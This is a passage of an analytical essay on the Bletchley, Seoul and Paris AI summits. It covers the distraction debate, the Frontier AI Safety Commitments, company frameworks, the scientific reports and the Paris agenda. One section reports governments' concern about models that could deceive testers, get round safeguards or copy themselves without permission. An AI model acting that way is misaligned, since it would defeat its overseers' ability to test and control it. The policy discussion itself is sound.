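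The organisers had a stronger case when they said that frontier risks had no forum. Donelan said on a podcast that there had been no in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". Marsh replied that many well-funded organisations, often linked to technology companies, already worked on catastrophic risks. But those were private bodies that could not bring 28 governments together or test a model against classified knowledge of weapons. Marsh was more convincing about influence. Technology companies had spent €113 million in a year lobbying the EU, while one of the main funds for European civil society groups working on AI had about €2 million a year. He thought governments should counter that imbalance.

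A narrow agenda may also have made it easier to include China, whose participation Clifford counted among the summit's main achievements. China would probably have found it hard to sign a detailed text on biometric surveillance. But it did endorse a declaration that mentions bias, privacy and human rights, so the vague wording may have mattered more than the choice of subject. The organisers also kept China out of the session on testing models, which Clifford said they had always meant for "like-minded" countries, so China was not part of the most concrete agreement on frontier AI.

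### Did talk of extinction distract the public?

Lulu Shi, an Oxford academic, said that focusing on human extinction "leads the debate away" from harms such as surveillance that punishes marginalised groups. Her comment appears in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a 'historic moment' or largely symbolic* (2024). *Nature*'s editors had made a similar criticism earlier in 2023.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the distraction claim into two steps: talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and the hype then draws effort away from present harms. Either step could be wrong. For instance, the success of ChatGPT might explain both the investment and the talk of extinction, in which case the talk need not have caused the investment.

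In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how these narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

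The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
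| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows should show negative results, but only one result is negative. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. But Study 2 was the only one with British participants, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

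These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightening headlines make people care less about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about attention over time, because participants saw five headlines once, whereas the coverage in 2023 went on for months. Participants could also rate two dangers nine out of ten, even if they had time to write to a politician about only one.

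Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they read. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and also found more concern when the messages were about everyday matters such as jobs or mental health. News coverage showed a similar pattern. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) ranked six kinds of risk by how much attention they got in English-language news from around the world, and existential risks ranked fifth, far below societal ones.

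### Did it distract governments?

In a review of the evidence, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that none of this settles whether governments diverted time and money from present harms. An official can care as much about discrimination as before and still spend the whole week on bioweapons.

Conference papers give one indication of where research effort went. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. But the total number of papers nearly tripled over the same period, so safety could have overtaken ethics without drawing researchers away from it. The growth in safety papers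 also has many possible causes besides a summit.

In Britain, the clearest shift of money was within the taskforce, from spreading the use of AI to studying its safety. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, reminded Donelan of this. Her committee thought the government's view of safety was too narrow, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee wanted more effort on economic opportunities and on near-term security and societal risks. Donelan rejected the criticism.

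The institute's £100 million was ten times the regulators' £10 million. The gap may be wider, since Mian told MPs that the £100 million covered only two financial years and that funding would continue at the same level until 2030. But nobody has shown that the regulators would have received the money if the institute had not existed.

Elsewhere, governments that joined the frontier agenda kept working on other harms. In the week of the summit, the Biden administration issued an executive order that covered biological weapons as well as AI in housing, policing and healthcare. Clark read MPs a list of AI uses from draft American rules for federal agencies, including tenant screening, facial matching and software that detects cheating by students. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that when African governments discussed AI safety at all, they wrote mostly about disinformation,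 privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. The countries studied included Kenya, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

The order of events in Britain also counts against the distraction claim. The government had decided in its March 2023 white paper to rely on existing regulators rather than a new law, two months before Sunak took up extinction risk. When the King's Speech in November contained no AI bill, Mian gave the same reason as before, that regulators had not shown they lacked powers. In support of the claim, the government quietly disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in early September, around the time the taskforce took the name "Frontier", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. The timing suggests a connection, but there is no evidence that one decision led to the other. The critics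 were right that Britain was doing too little about present harms. The summit probably didn't cause that, although it gave ministers an easy answer when people complained.

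## Did the Seoul summit broaden the agenda or deepen the focus on frontier risk?

The Seoul summit of May 2024 broadened the agenda and deepened the focus on frontier risk, but in different documents. National leaders added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals of the summits, and their ministers wrote about energy, skills and culture. The most specific promises, however, were about frontier AI. Sixteen companies committed to saying when a model would be too dangerous to release.

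### Three goals instead of one

South Korea wanted a wider agenda than Britain had set at Bletchley. President Yoon Suk Yeol opened the summit by promising to "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity" (quoted in CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*). The leaders of ten countries and the EU met by video on 21 May and recognised safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024).

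The leaders added goals to the agenda rather than harms. They referred to a "broad range of risks" but left out bias and fairness, which governments had mentioned at Bletchley, and did not mention jobs. The closest they came to naming a specific harm was the gap between people and countries that benefit from AI and those that don't. They also favoured rules to promote cultural, linguistic and gender diversity and limit AI's environmental impact, but did not say who should write them.

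The leaders' firmest new promise was that they "will actively include" a wide range of people in discussions of AI governance. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) noted that this went further than Bletchley, where unions and campaigners had complained of exclusion, but found that most of the declaration repeated earlier commitments. The promise was also easy to keep because the leaders set no date for including these people and did not offer them a vote.

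Some critics thought the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual among international meetings on AI, and CSIS saw some merit in that criticism. But the leaders set hardly any tasks for the new goals, so the new goals took little away from the work on frontier AI.

### What ministers wrote about harms, energy and work

Ministers met in Seoul the next day. The safety part of their AI Seoul Summit Ministerial Statement begins with the "full spectrum" of AI risks, including those from the use of current systems, which would cover a tenant-screening program. Four of the next five clauses are about frontier AI, and the fifth is about cooperation between safety institutes.

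Governments at Seoul were more precise about loss of control than those at Bletchley had been. They worried about models that might get round safeguards, deceive people or copy themselves without permission. They also distinguished a model's capability to evade oversight from its "propensity" to do so. A model that could deceive its testers but almost never does is less worrying than one that often does.

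Most of the newer subjects came under innovation or inclusivity:

| Subject | Part of the statement | What the ministers did |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Innovation | Encouraged companies to use low-power chips and efficient data centres |
| Work | Innovation | Welcomed efforts to explore retraining workers as "confident users and developers of AI" |
| Public services | Innovation | Recognised "transformative benefits" in areas such as welfare and healthcare |
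| Culture and language | Safety and inclusivity | Recognised that safety tests need to consider different cultures and languages |
| Access to AI | Inclusivity | Committed themselves to promoting AI education and digital literacy |

The theme under which ministers placed a subject affected how they saw the problem. Under innovation, they treated automation as a reason to retrain workers and wrote nothing about people who might lose their jobs anyway. They presented welfare only as an opportunity, although critics of Bletchley had complained about governments using AI to look for benefit fraud. On energy, South Korea also had a commercial interest as a major chip producer. Its science ministry said the statement included the country's vision for low-power chips, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024).

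The clause on culture and language was the best link between the two agendas. A model might refuse to help with a weapon in English but agree in a language its developer had barely tested, so testing in more languages would improve both inclusion and safety.

China is not among the countries listed at the top of the statement, although it attended in person and joined the discussion on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reported that Chinese representatives signed a ministerial statement, but the list contradicts this, and The Independent reported that China had not signed. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did sign the summit's agreement on frontier AI.

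### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced an agreement called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the summit's first day. Its 16 original signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Magic, Minimax, NVIDIA and 01.AI joined later.

The idea was already familiar in the industry. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had introduced it in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. In Seoul the companies promised to publish a "safety framework" of this kind before the Paris summit. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. Its central steps are:

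1. Assess the risks of each frontier model, including before release and, where appropriate, during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, and give examples.
3. Explain how safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. Explain what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, it will "not to develop or deploy" the model at all.

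Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, for example, a model reaches one threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic must have stronger safeguards in place for any model that reaches this threshold.

Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Governments can advise "as appropriate", and a company can keep commercially sensitive details from the public. Companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments. Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley, welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*).

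The commitments covered only frontier AI. The companies agreed to consider the context in which people would use a model, but promised only to "prioritize research" on societal harms. In the announcement, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, nevertheless named misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns.

Fourteen companies also signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge at a forum alongside the summit. The Philippine News Agency reported that the pledge covered responsible AI, sustainability and sharing AI's benefits fairly. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Samsung and Naver signed both the pledge and the frontier commitments. The pledge was broader than the frontier commitments but, unlike them, had no deadline.

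Andrew Ng, who runs the AI venture studio AI Fund, told the same forum that risks are "a function of the application, not the technology". He wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI rather than general-purpose models. Critics of the Bletchley summit also wanted more attention to how people use AI, but many of them would have wanted to regulate model developers too.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

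The UK institute published *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, which gives advice on how to write a framework. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, including ten of the original 16. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

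Some of the published frameworks omit central parts of what the companies promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a model's release and eight for halting its development. Only six companies did all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The gaps METR found are more credible because it helped invent these frameworks and is generally sympathetic to them.

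METR also listed the dangers that each company planned to watch for. Sorted into broad groups, they are:

| Danger | Companies covering it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyber-attacks or malicious software | 11 |
| Loss of control, or AI that automates AI research | 8 |
| Large-scale manipulation or persuasion | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |

None of the 12 companies listed job losses or energy use as risks. Only Cohere and NVIDIA covered discrimination, so a company could include a societal harm if it wanted to. Cohere left out the risk of AI copying itself or acting autonomously, arguing that the research was still immature. Most of the others thought that waiting for better evidence would be too dangerous.

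Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria came from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores were likely. The researchers judged the documents rather than the companies' conduct. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

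It is fairer to compare the companies with each other. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. Stelling and colleagues also found that many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, and that several measured their own risks against those of competitors. If each company accepts as much risk as its rivals do, one company's lapse can lower the standard for all of them.

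xAI was the clearest case of a company weakening its framework. Its draft had specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft thresholds on tests of cyber-attack skills. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results, despite having promised to share those results.

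Frameworks change often, even at companies that take them seriously. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and has since reached version 3.4. The Seoul commitments allow such changes if companies explain them publicly. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked Anthropic first for safety overall and gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek never did.

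The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework had more effect once lawmakers used it. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Companies can also use a framework to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires thresholds for "catastrophic risk", so it also wrote the narrow focus of the Seoul commitments into law.

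### Cooperation between the institutes

The leaders attached a second agreement, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), to their declaration. They wanted public bodies such as the safety institutes to make their testing methods compatible. Possible steps included sharing information about models, creating evaluations together and monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents".

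The statement does not use the word "frontier," so an institute could have read it as permission to track wrongful decisions about welfare benefits as well as dangerous models. But the cooperation was likely to start with evaluations of advanced models, because that was the main work of the existing British and American institutes.

CSIS counted the growing number of AI safety institutes among the summit's main results. Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced plans for one. According to *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (Ramage, 2024), US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said during the summit that she would bring the institutes together in San Francisco later that year. The international network began there in November.

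### A scientific report with a wider view

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) gave the Seoul summit its broadest account of harm. It presented interim findings from 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations. The UK institute hosted the secretariat, but the writers fully controlled the content.

The interim report covered many kinds of harm, but only from general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It concentrated on the most advanced of these models. It left out narrow AI for lack of time, but acknowledged that narrow AI could cause biased hiring decisions and car crashes.

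Its three categories sort risks by how harm arises. In malicious use, someone wants to do damage. In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves in a way nobody intended. Systemic risks come from the wide development and adoption of AI and can arise even when each system works properly.

Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, kept these categories in the first full edition, written by 96 experts and published before the Paris summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, kept them again but covered fewer harms:

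| Category | Interim report, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, disinformation, cyber-attacks, misuse of science | Fake content, manipulation, cyber-attacks, biological and chemical attacks | Fake content and crime, manipulation, cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Faulty products, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
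| Systemic risks | Jobs, global AI divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | The same six | Jobs, human autonomy |

The first two versions of the report covered much more than the company commitments did. Yet ministers in Seoul described the interim report as a study of the risks "associated with frontier AI", which gave little indication that it had chapters on copyright and the labour market.

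Some of the difference had a practical reason. A threshold is a poor remedy for a problem like job losses, which could result from thousands of employers using a model that works exactly as intended. No developer could find that risk by testing its own model, and withholding the model would do little if employers could buy a rival's.

With bias and privacy, by contrast, a developer can measure at least part of the risk. Bengio reported that users could sometimes extract personal information from a model's training data with carefully chosen inputs. Before releasing a model, a company could set a limit on how often that happens. The commitments didn't require such a limit because they were about "severe risks", which most companies took to mean weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control.

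The 2026 edition came closer to the companies' priorities. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They argued that a careful review was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and that a narrower report would complement a new UN scientific panel on AI. Britain had made a similar argument in 2023, when it left wider harms to other international bodies.

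The evidence on biological weapons had also changed. In May 2024, the interim report found no strong evidence that current models would help someone make one. During 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. This was a good reason to study biological weapons more closely, but not to drop bias, which the interim report had called well evidenced and unsolved.

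## How did the Paris summit change what the meetings were about?

The Paris summit of February 2025 was mainly about the benefits of AI, who would share in them, and how to pay for the computing power AI requires. Safety became one subject among several. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the summit and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired it. The final statement did not include misuse or loss of control, the two risks Britain had chosen to focus on at Bletchley fifteen months earlier.

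### From "safety" to "action"

France had settled on the new name by May 2024, when the leaders at the AI Seoul Summit said in their declaration that they looked forward to an "AI Action Summit".

Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, led the preparations. She gave two reasons for the summit's name in a podcast interview, which Neuillé (2025) quotes in *From Safety To Action*. She thought talk of safety tends to "prevent people from being on the front foot", and after two summits she wanted to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet". Only the first reason explains why the word "safety" was dropped, since governments could also have shown progress at a safety summit by acting on the company commitments from Seoul.

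Bouverot also doubted part of the Bletchley agenda. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, noted that the French government's AI commission, which she had co-chaired, called existential risks hypothetical. She saw no evidence yet that AI could escape human control, and the organisers left that possibility off the Paris agenda. French policy was not always consistent with this view. In May 2024, according to Neuillé, France had issued a joint declaration with China that dealt with existential risks from AI.

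The organisers divided the work into five themes, which Krishnamurthy (2025) describes in *AI Action Summit*:

- public-interest AI, meaning open infrastructure that anyone can use for social, economic or environmental purposes
- the future of work
- innovation and culture, with special attention to the creative industries
- trust in AI, based on a scientific consensus about safety and security
- global governance of AI

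At the Paris summit, safety was part of the trust theme. Officials working on that theme dealt with the international network of safety institutes, the scientific report and the companies' frontier commitments, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025). The network also held its second meeting in Paris. The technical work therefore continued, but it was no longer the summit's main focus.

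Besides co-chairing the summit, India sat on the steering committee and all five working groups, and co-chaired the group on governance, according to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. The organisers reported strong demand from developing countries for access to AI, for training and for independence from foreign suppliers. If most of a country's people speak a language that chatbots handle badly, its government may worry more about being left out than about a rogue model. Modi asked both for models that need less data and energy and for shared standards to "address risks and build trust", as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

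The organisers also consulted 800 companies and civil society groups, and more than 700 people or organisations joined the working groups. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries came to Paris, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Unions and campaigners had complained in 2023 that too few people were included, and France largely addressed that complaint.

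### What the signatories agreed

The signatories listed six priorities: wider access to AI, open and trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and international coordination. They attached new projects to three of these priorities.

The project on access was the platform for public-interest AI that nine countries launched to support shared data, computing power, training and audits. It could, for example, pay for a public dataset in a language that the big American developers have neglected.

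The priority on trustworthy AI lists seven adjectives, of which "open" matters most for policy. Anyone can download an open model and adapt it, which reduces the control of a few large companies. But as participants at Bletchley had pointed out, its developer can't withdraw it after discovering that it helps people make weapons. The signatories asked for AI that is open, safe and secure without discussing how these goals might conflict.

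The Paris signatories included market concentration in their declaration. Neither of the earlier declarations had mentioned it, although critics such as Amba Kak had raised it at Bletchley. The wording was garbled ("avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development"), and nobody took on the task of avoiding it.

The Paris signatories hoped that AI would improve productivity, skills and working conditions. They mentioned its "impacts" on the job market but not job losses. The observatories they wanted on AI and work came about in some form, since Australia joined a voluntary network for exchanging knowledge on the subject.

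On energy, the new element in Paris was a plan to measure how much electricity AI uses. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, was to open an observatory on 10 April 2025 to collect the data. The signatories also wrote that a summit had discussed AI and energy for the first time, but this was exaggerated, because ministers in Seoul had already encouraged companies to use less power.

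The Paris statement covers safety in three sentences. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the "voluntary commitments launched there", and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. They did not refer to frontier AI. In Seoul, ministers had hoped to have proposals ready before Paris for thresholds at which a frontier model's risks become severe. The Paris statement contains no such proposals, so the only thresholds at that stage were those companies had written for themselves.

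The table compares the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration with the Seoul leaders' declaration and the Paris statement. The word counts leave out titles, notes and lists of countries.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | About 1,135 | About 680 | About 795 |
| "Safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| "Risk", including "risks" and "risk-based" | 18 | 4 | 1 |
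| "Inclusive" | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| "Sustainable" | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Harms named | Misuse, loss of control, disinformation, bias, threats to privacy | Digital divides | Digital divides, market concentration, threats to information integrity |
| Most concrete step | Support for a research network on frontier AI safety | Cooperation between safety institutes | Platform for public-interest AI |
| Legally binding steps | None | None | None |
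| Sums of money | None | None | None |

The texts differ in length, so uses per 1,000 words are a fairer comparison. "Risk" fell from about 16 at Bletchley to about 1 in Paris, and "safety" fell from about 11 to 5. "Sustainable" rose from fewer than 3 to more than 7. "Inclusive" barely changed, at about 5 in both, although it was in the title of the Paris statement and critics had called Bletchley exclusive.

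Safety is less prominent in the Paris statement than its four uses of the word suggest, because none of them gives anyone a new task. One is part of the name of the Bletchley summit, another refers to past cooperation, a third is in a long list of topics for "global reflection", and the last is in a general remark that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety".

### A social agenda and an economic one

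France broadened the summits to include social and economic agendas. The social agenda covered work, energy and public-interest AI, and resembled what many critics of Bletchley had asked for. The economic agenda, which they had not asked for, focused on building AI faster in Europe.

Most of the money was on the economic side. CSIS reported that France had secured commitments to invest more than €109 billion over the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, announced a further €200 billion plan for the whole EU, made up of €150 billion that investors and companies had pledged and €50 billion that the Commission would add.

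Macron and von der Leyen also promised lighter regulation, though Macron insisted that people would reject AI they couldn't trust. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Around the same time, the EU dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, as Tasioulas, Cofone and Green note in *The Paris AI Summit*. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim damages, so dropping it was a loss for the social agenda.

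Macron's account of the European model of AI had changed too. CSIS noted that he talked about protecting intellectual property, creativity and children, whereas the EU had usually emphasised fundamental rights and trustworthiness.

The two agendas conflicted most clearly over energy. In their press kit, the organisers called AI's growing use of fossil fuels untenable and predicted that the industry would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. They also promoted France as a location for data centres, and reconciled the two positions by pointing to nuclear power. Macron made the same offer to investors with the phrase "plug, baby, plug", a play on President Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill". France's net electricity exports in 2024 were 89 terawatt-hours, enough to run about 100 data centres of 100 megawatts each for a year. But neighbouring countries were already using that electricity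 and would have to replace it if new data centres took it.

### Vance's speech

US Vice-President JD Vance spoke on 11 February. He told the summit that his subject was the opportunity in AI, and that safety had been the theme of an earlier conference. The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) shows that he made four main points:

1. The United States would keep its lead in AI and remain the preferred partner of other countries.
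2. Excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
3. AI must be free of ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool of censorship.
4. AI should create jobs and make workers more productive, and it would "never replace human beings".

He mainly criticised European law. He said the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the EU's privacy rules burdened small firms with legal costs. He said his administration "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the rules on American technology companies. He also said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", a line that The Spectator's *Read* picked out.

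Vance still warned of dangers, and said that accepting cheap technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining" a country to a master that wants to seize its information infrastructure. But he treated regulation as the main problem, blamed European governments for it, and proposed deregulation as the remedy. His framing of AI risk was as complete as Britain's in 2023, but it located the danger in governments rather than in malicious users and uncontrolled models.

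Vance's best argument was that large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules and small rivals often can't, so a company that asks for regulation may be protecting its position. Some critics of Bletchley had made a similar point. Tasioulas and colleagues replied that anyone who takes this seriously should also enforce competition law against the largest companies, and they doubted that the Trump administration would. They were also sceptical of his hopes for jobs, because employers can use AI to replace workers and he offered no policy to stop them.

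US Vice President JD Vance welcomed the "deregulatory flavor" of many conversations at the summit. CSIS thought that he and Macron agreed on playing down risk and rights in favour of investment. If so, the two governments agreed on more of the economic agenda than the American refusal to sign the summit declaration suggested.

### Two refusals

The United States gave no official reason for not signing, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS had heard that American officials objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account is second-hand, though it would fit Vance's speech.

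A government spokesperson said Britain had not signed because, although it agreed with much of the text, it wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and a better treatment of national security. Five months later Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the same reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

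The complaint about security has some basis. The Paris statement does not contain the word "security", whereas governments at Bletchley had singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and ministers in Seoul had written at length about weapons. The complaint about clarity is weaker, because Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit and signed a declaration there that called for governance frameworks without saying who should write them.

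Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was hard to tell what in the statement the government disagreed with. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, wondered whether the government was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*). Downing Street denied that the decision had anything to do with the US. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, approved of the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

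Britain's official reasons for not signing the Paris statement are probably sincere, since the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days later. But governments often sign imperfect statements, especially non-binding ones. Britain may have refused this time because it wanted to avoid a public split with the Trump administration, though nobody has produced direct evidence of this.

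### How many countries signed?

Published counts of signatories range from 57 to 61. The list from the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, and The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gave the same number. Adding the EU and the African Union Commission makes 60, so the BBC's figure of 60 "countries" probably includes those two. Tasioulas and colleagues counted 57 states, perhaps from the AI Action Summit's first list, which left out Cambodia.

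The figure of 61 is harder to explain. CSIS used it for countries and regional blocs together, so a single late signature would account for it. But Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the two blocs, and that is at least three more countries than either list contains. Some writers may have mistaken the total for the number of countries.

### Too little safety, or too little substance?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement on the company's website. He expected AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He thought governments should make companies be open about their safety plans and should help outside evaluators measure the risks of cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report, also told Axios (*"Don't miss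 out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025) that leaders had missed the chance to take major risks seriously. His report came out just before the summit, but discussion of it was left to a side event while company executives took the main stage.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, had urged countries not to sign the summit statement. Its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the statement's weakness for the American and British refusals. That may be partly true of Britain, but tougher language on safety would hardly have persuaded Vance.

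People who worked on social harms were often just as disappointed. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Euronews that "sustainable" and "inclusive" were "devoid of any meaning" unless governments agreed on what they meant, and that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more" (Davies, 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*). She did welcome the energy observatory, the part of the statement that came closest to a defined task. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute thought the statement did too little about real harms, and that the summit should have talked more about poorer countries' access to computing power.

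Although they used different language, both groups of critics wanted governments to do more than list priorities. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, complained that the statement neither built on the safety commitments of the earlier summits nor offered any way to hold companies accountable for harm. Amodei wanted governments to track AI's effects on employment and eventually make sure that everyone shared in the gains.

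The strongest defence of the summit came from people who looked beyond its statement. Mike Bracken, a consultant on digital government, told Computer Weekly that the summits that matter result in "institutions, money, change and delivery". He had in mind Current AI, a new foundation for public-interest AI, and the Coalition for Sustainable AI, an alliance on AI's environmental impact. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp, the directors of AlgorithmWatch, also welcomed Current AI, which put some of the summit's money towards AI for society. They declined to join the coalition, which they considered "window-dressing" because its members accepted no enforceable obligations. They worried more that governments had adopted the industry's belief in ever bigger models and then asked for clean electricity to run them.

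Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the change of subject, preferring the attention to human rights, inclusion and work in Paris to the talk of existential threats at Bletchley. That is a fair judgement on the choice of topics, but the signatories in Paris gave the new topics little more attention than bias and privacy had received at Bletchley, and they no longer gave much to the old topics.

### Why did the subject change?

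France had chosen the name "AI Action Summit" at least five months before Trump won the election of November 2024, so the change of US government does not explain it. Vance's speech also came too late to shape the summit statement, since the EU Council had circulated an almost identical draft on 7 February, four days before he spoke. The clearest difference is that the drafters had claimed progress towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", while the signatories only took note of discussions on governance elsewhere.

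American diplomats could have influenced earlier drafts, but if they did, they had little success removing the references to gender equality and human rights. Trump's return better explains why the United States didn't sign, and perhaps some of the European enthusiasm for cutting red tape. Tasioulas and colleagues thought American pressure, including the threat of tariffs, was pushing the EU towards lighter regulation.

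Competition with China mainly affected the mood of the summit. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that anyone could use for free, and the American chipmaker Nvidia's share price fell by 17%. This made it easier to argue that Europe could catch up and had to hurry. It also strengthened the French case for cheaper, open models. But the summit already had its name and broad agenda by then, and China signed the statement.

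France's own interests explain more of the change. Mistral AI, the country's best-known AI developer, was worth over $6 billion and made open models. France had already tried to loosen the EU's AI Act, partly to protect Mistral, and Macron wrote in the press kit that the future of AI was a matter of "sovereignty and strategic independence". The line on market concentration also suited France, since the dominant companies were American. Earlier hosts had also used the summits to promote their own interests. South Korea promoted low-power chips in Seoul, and Britain used Bletchley to present itself as a leader in AI safety.

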